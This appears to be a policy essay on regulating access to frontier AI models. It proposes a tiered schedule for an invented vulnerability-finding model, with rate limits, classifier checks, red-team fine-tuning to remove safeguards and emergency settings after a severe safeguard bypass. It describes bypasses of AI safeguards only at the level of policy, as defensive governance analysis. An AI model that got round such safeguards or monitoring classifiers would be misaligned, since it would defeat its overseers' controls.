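Numbers in a statute are clear, and nobody can change them quietly, but they are slow to correct. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish complained that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. The EU's AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can amend the compute threshold without a new law.

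An agency can act faster than a legislature if it has the power. New York's new AI office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act, but the Act contains no access limits, and the additions it mentions concern reporting and publication. US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a legislature that wants an agency to set rate limits should say so explicitly. Ordinary federal rulemaking, with a published draft and public comments, often takes a year or more.

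Companies know their models best and can change a setting in an afternoon, but they earn more from settings that allow more access. The state laws let companies write their own risk frameworks and give no official the power to reject a weak one.

The best arrangement is probably for the statute to fix the list of levers, the deadlines and the penalties, and for the company to propose the levers' values with supporting evidence. The agency would have 30 days to accept or replace those values. If it missed the deadline, the company's values would take effect. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but an overloaded agency would let some bad proposals through.

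### An illustration: a model that finds software flaws

The model and numbers in this example are invented. An American company hosts a model that finds software flaws better than anything the public can use. The safeguard settings use four categories from Anthropic: prohibited uses (such as making ransomware), high-risk uses (such as writing exploits, which professionals also need), low-risk uses (such as finding flaws that other tools can find) and benign uses (such as fixing known flaws).

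| Lever | Public | Verified defenders | Outside researchers | Foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delay | 60 days | None | None | None, once an allied government has vouched for them |
| Rate limit (output tokens a day for security work) | 200,000 | 50 million | 5 million | 50 million |
| Response latency | Up to 60 seconds while a classifier checks security answers | No added delay | No added delay | No added delay |
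| Safeguard strength | Low-risk and benign uses only | High-risk uses too, on registered targets | No safeguards, but only on a sealed test network | Can find new flaws but not write exploits |
| Fine-tuning rights | None | On the company's servers, with tests before use | On the company's servers, including attempts to remove safeguards | None |
| Weight access | None | None | Remote study of the internals, but no copy | None |

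The rate limits apply per customer and only to security work, so a business that uses the model for accounting has no legal cap. Matching one defender's allowance would take 250 public accounts (50 million ÷ 200,000), and each would still have the public safeguards. Researchers get access before the public because a bypass is easiest to fix before launch. Foreign partners can't use the model to write exploits at first because the company will find it harder to check that they have permission to attack a target, but they could be allowed to after an audit.

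Two events change the public's settings before the six months are up:

| Lever | An open-weight model matches it | Someone finds a severe bypass (CJS-3 or CJS-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | Ends | If still running, continues until a repair passes testing |
| Rate limit | No cap on security work | 20,000 tokens a day |
| Response latency | No added delay | Up to five minutes, for a second check |
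| Safeguard strength | Allows whatever security work the open model can do, except prohibited uses | Benign uses only |
| Fine-tuning rights | On the company's servers, with tests | No change |
| Weight access | No change | No change |

An official tester would have to confirm that the open model matches the restricted one on the same tasks, with the open model's safeguards removed. The rules on access to the restricted model's weights would stay the same, because a match at hacking doesn't show what the model can do in biology, and nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Keeping the ban on prohibited uses would put little burden on honest users, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who switched to the open model.

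Copying the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk would undermine this part of the schedule. The definition disregards information that people can already get elsewhere, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model, so restrictions would stay in place no matter how many open models caught up.

After a severe bypass, defenders would keep their settings, since they already have most of the abilities it unlocks and may be needed to repair the damage. Foreign partners would keep their access but get the updated classifier, because the bypass might let them write exploits. The agency would give the company the score and its reasons for it, and the emergency settings would lapse after 14 days unless an outside reviewer agreed to extend them. If an open model had already matched this one, the bypass would give attackers nothing new and would score CJS-0, so the settings would stay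 the same.

### Why fine grades may fail

Even six months may be too long for a setting, because an open model may catch up sooner and the agency may not notice right away. Linking the setting to a milestone would help. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki under which companies would not cross a capability limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A release delay could similarly end once software makers had fixed most of the serious flaws that partners found. The delay would still need a maximum length, or one slow software maker could hold up a launch indefinitely.

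Agencies also lack the data to choose good numbers. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and they publish little about how often vetted users misuse a model. None of the evaluation services that Ansari examined signs its results so that outsiders can verify them. Illinois partly addresses this by letting auditors see unredacted documents and barring them from having a financial interest in the developer. However, the auditors check whether a company followed the law and its own framework, not whether its settings make sense. Nobody knows how many more break-ins a cap of 400,000 tokens would allow than one of 200,000. The first numbers in a real schedule would also be guesses, so a statute should require a year of reporting before it imposes any binding caps.

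Lobbying is the hardest problem to fix. The illustration has 24 settings for a single model, and somebody could profit from changing almost any of them. A single threshold has already caused a public fight. Since June, Anthropic has proposed regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an October post in which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that a draft bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that the threshold was about 100 times below leading models.

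Four days later, McCandlish disclosed a figure that puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models within a factor of ten of the proposed line or below it. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, but can't show this because the others keep their figures secret. A simpler way to address Sacks's concern about small companies is to exempt those with low revenue, as the states do for their heaviest duties.

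### The case for two or three tiers

A simpler statute would have a standard tier for everyone and a verified tier for people who pass published checks. It would set one test for the standard tier in each dangerous field. For example, the model might be allowed to complete at most 2% of advanced attack requests in an independent test. The company could meet that limit with any combination of levers, and the regulator would have to defend one number instead of 24. For the verified tier, the statute would require clear criteria, reasons for refusals and a quick appeal.

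OpenAI's experience with Daybreak somewhat supports this approach, since members of its middle tier got barely more help with advanced requests than the public did. A middle tier may still be useful for everyday defensive work, but a company can offer one without a law that defines it.

Outside researchers need a third tier because, unlike most defenders, they have to examine and retrain the model. An independent body should choose who gets access to it, because the company has a conflict of interest.

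With fewer tiers, each boundary matters more. A small security firm that narrowly fails the checks gets only the access the public has, and companies will lobby over admission instead of rate limits. But outsiders can follow an argument about who qualifies more easily than one about two dozen technical settings.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is even simpler. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would limit blocking to models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This may suit the worst cases, but a block is all or nothing, and a model that made ordinary computer break-ins much easier might never reach the threshold. Two or three tiers would cover that model without requiring legislators to guess the right number of tokens.
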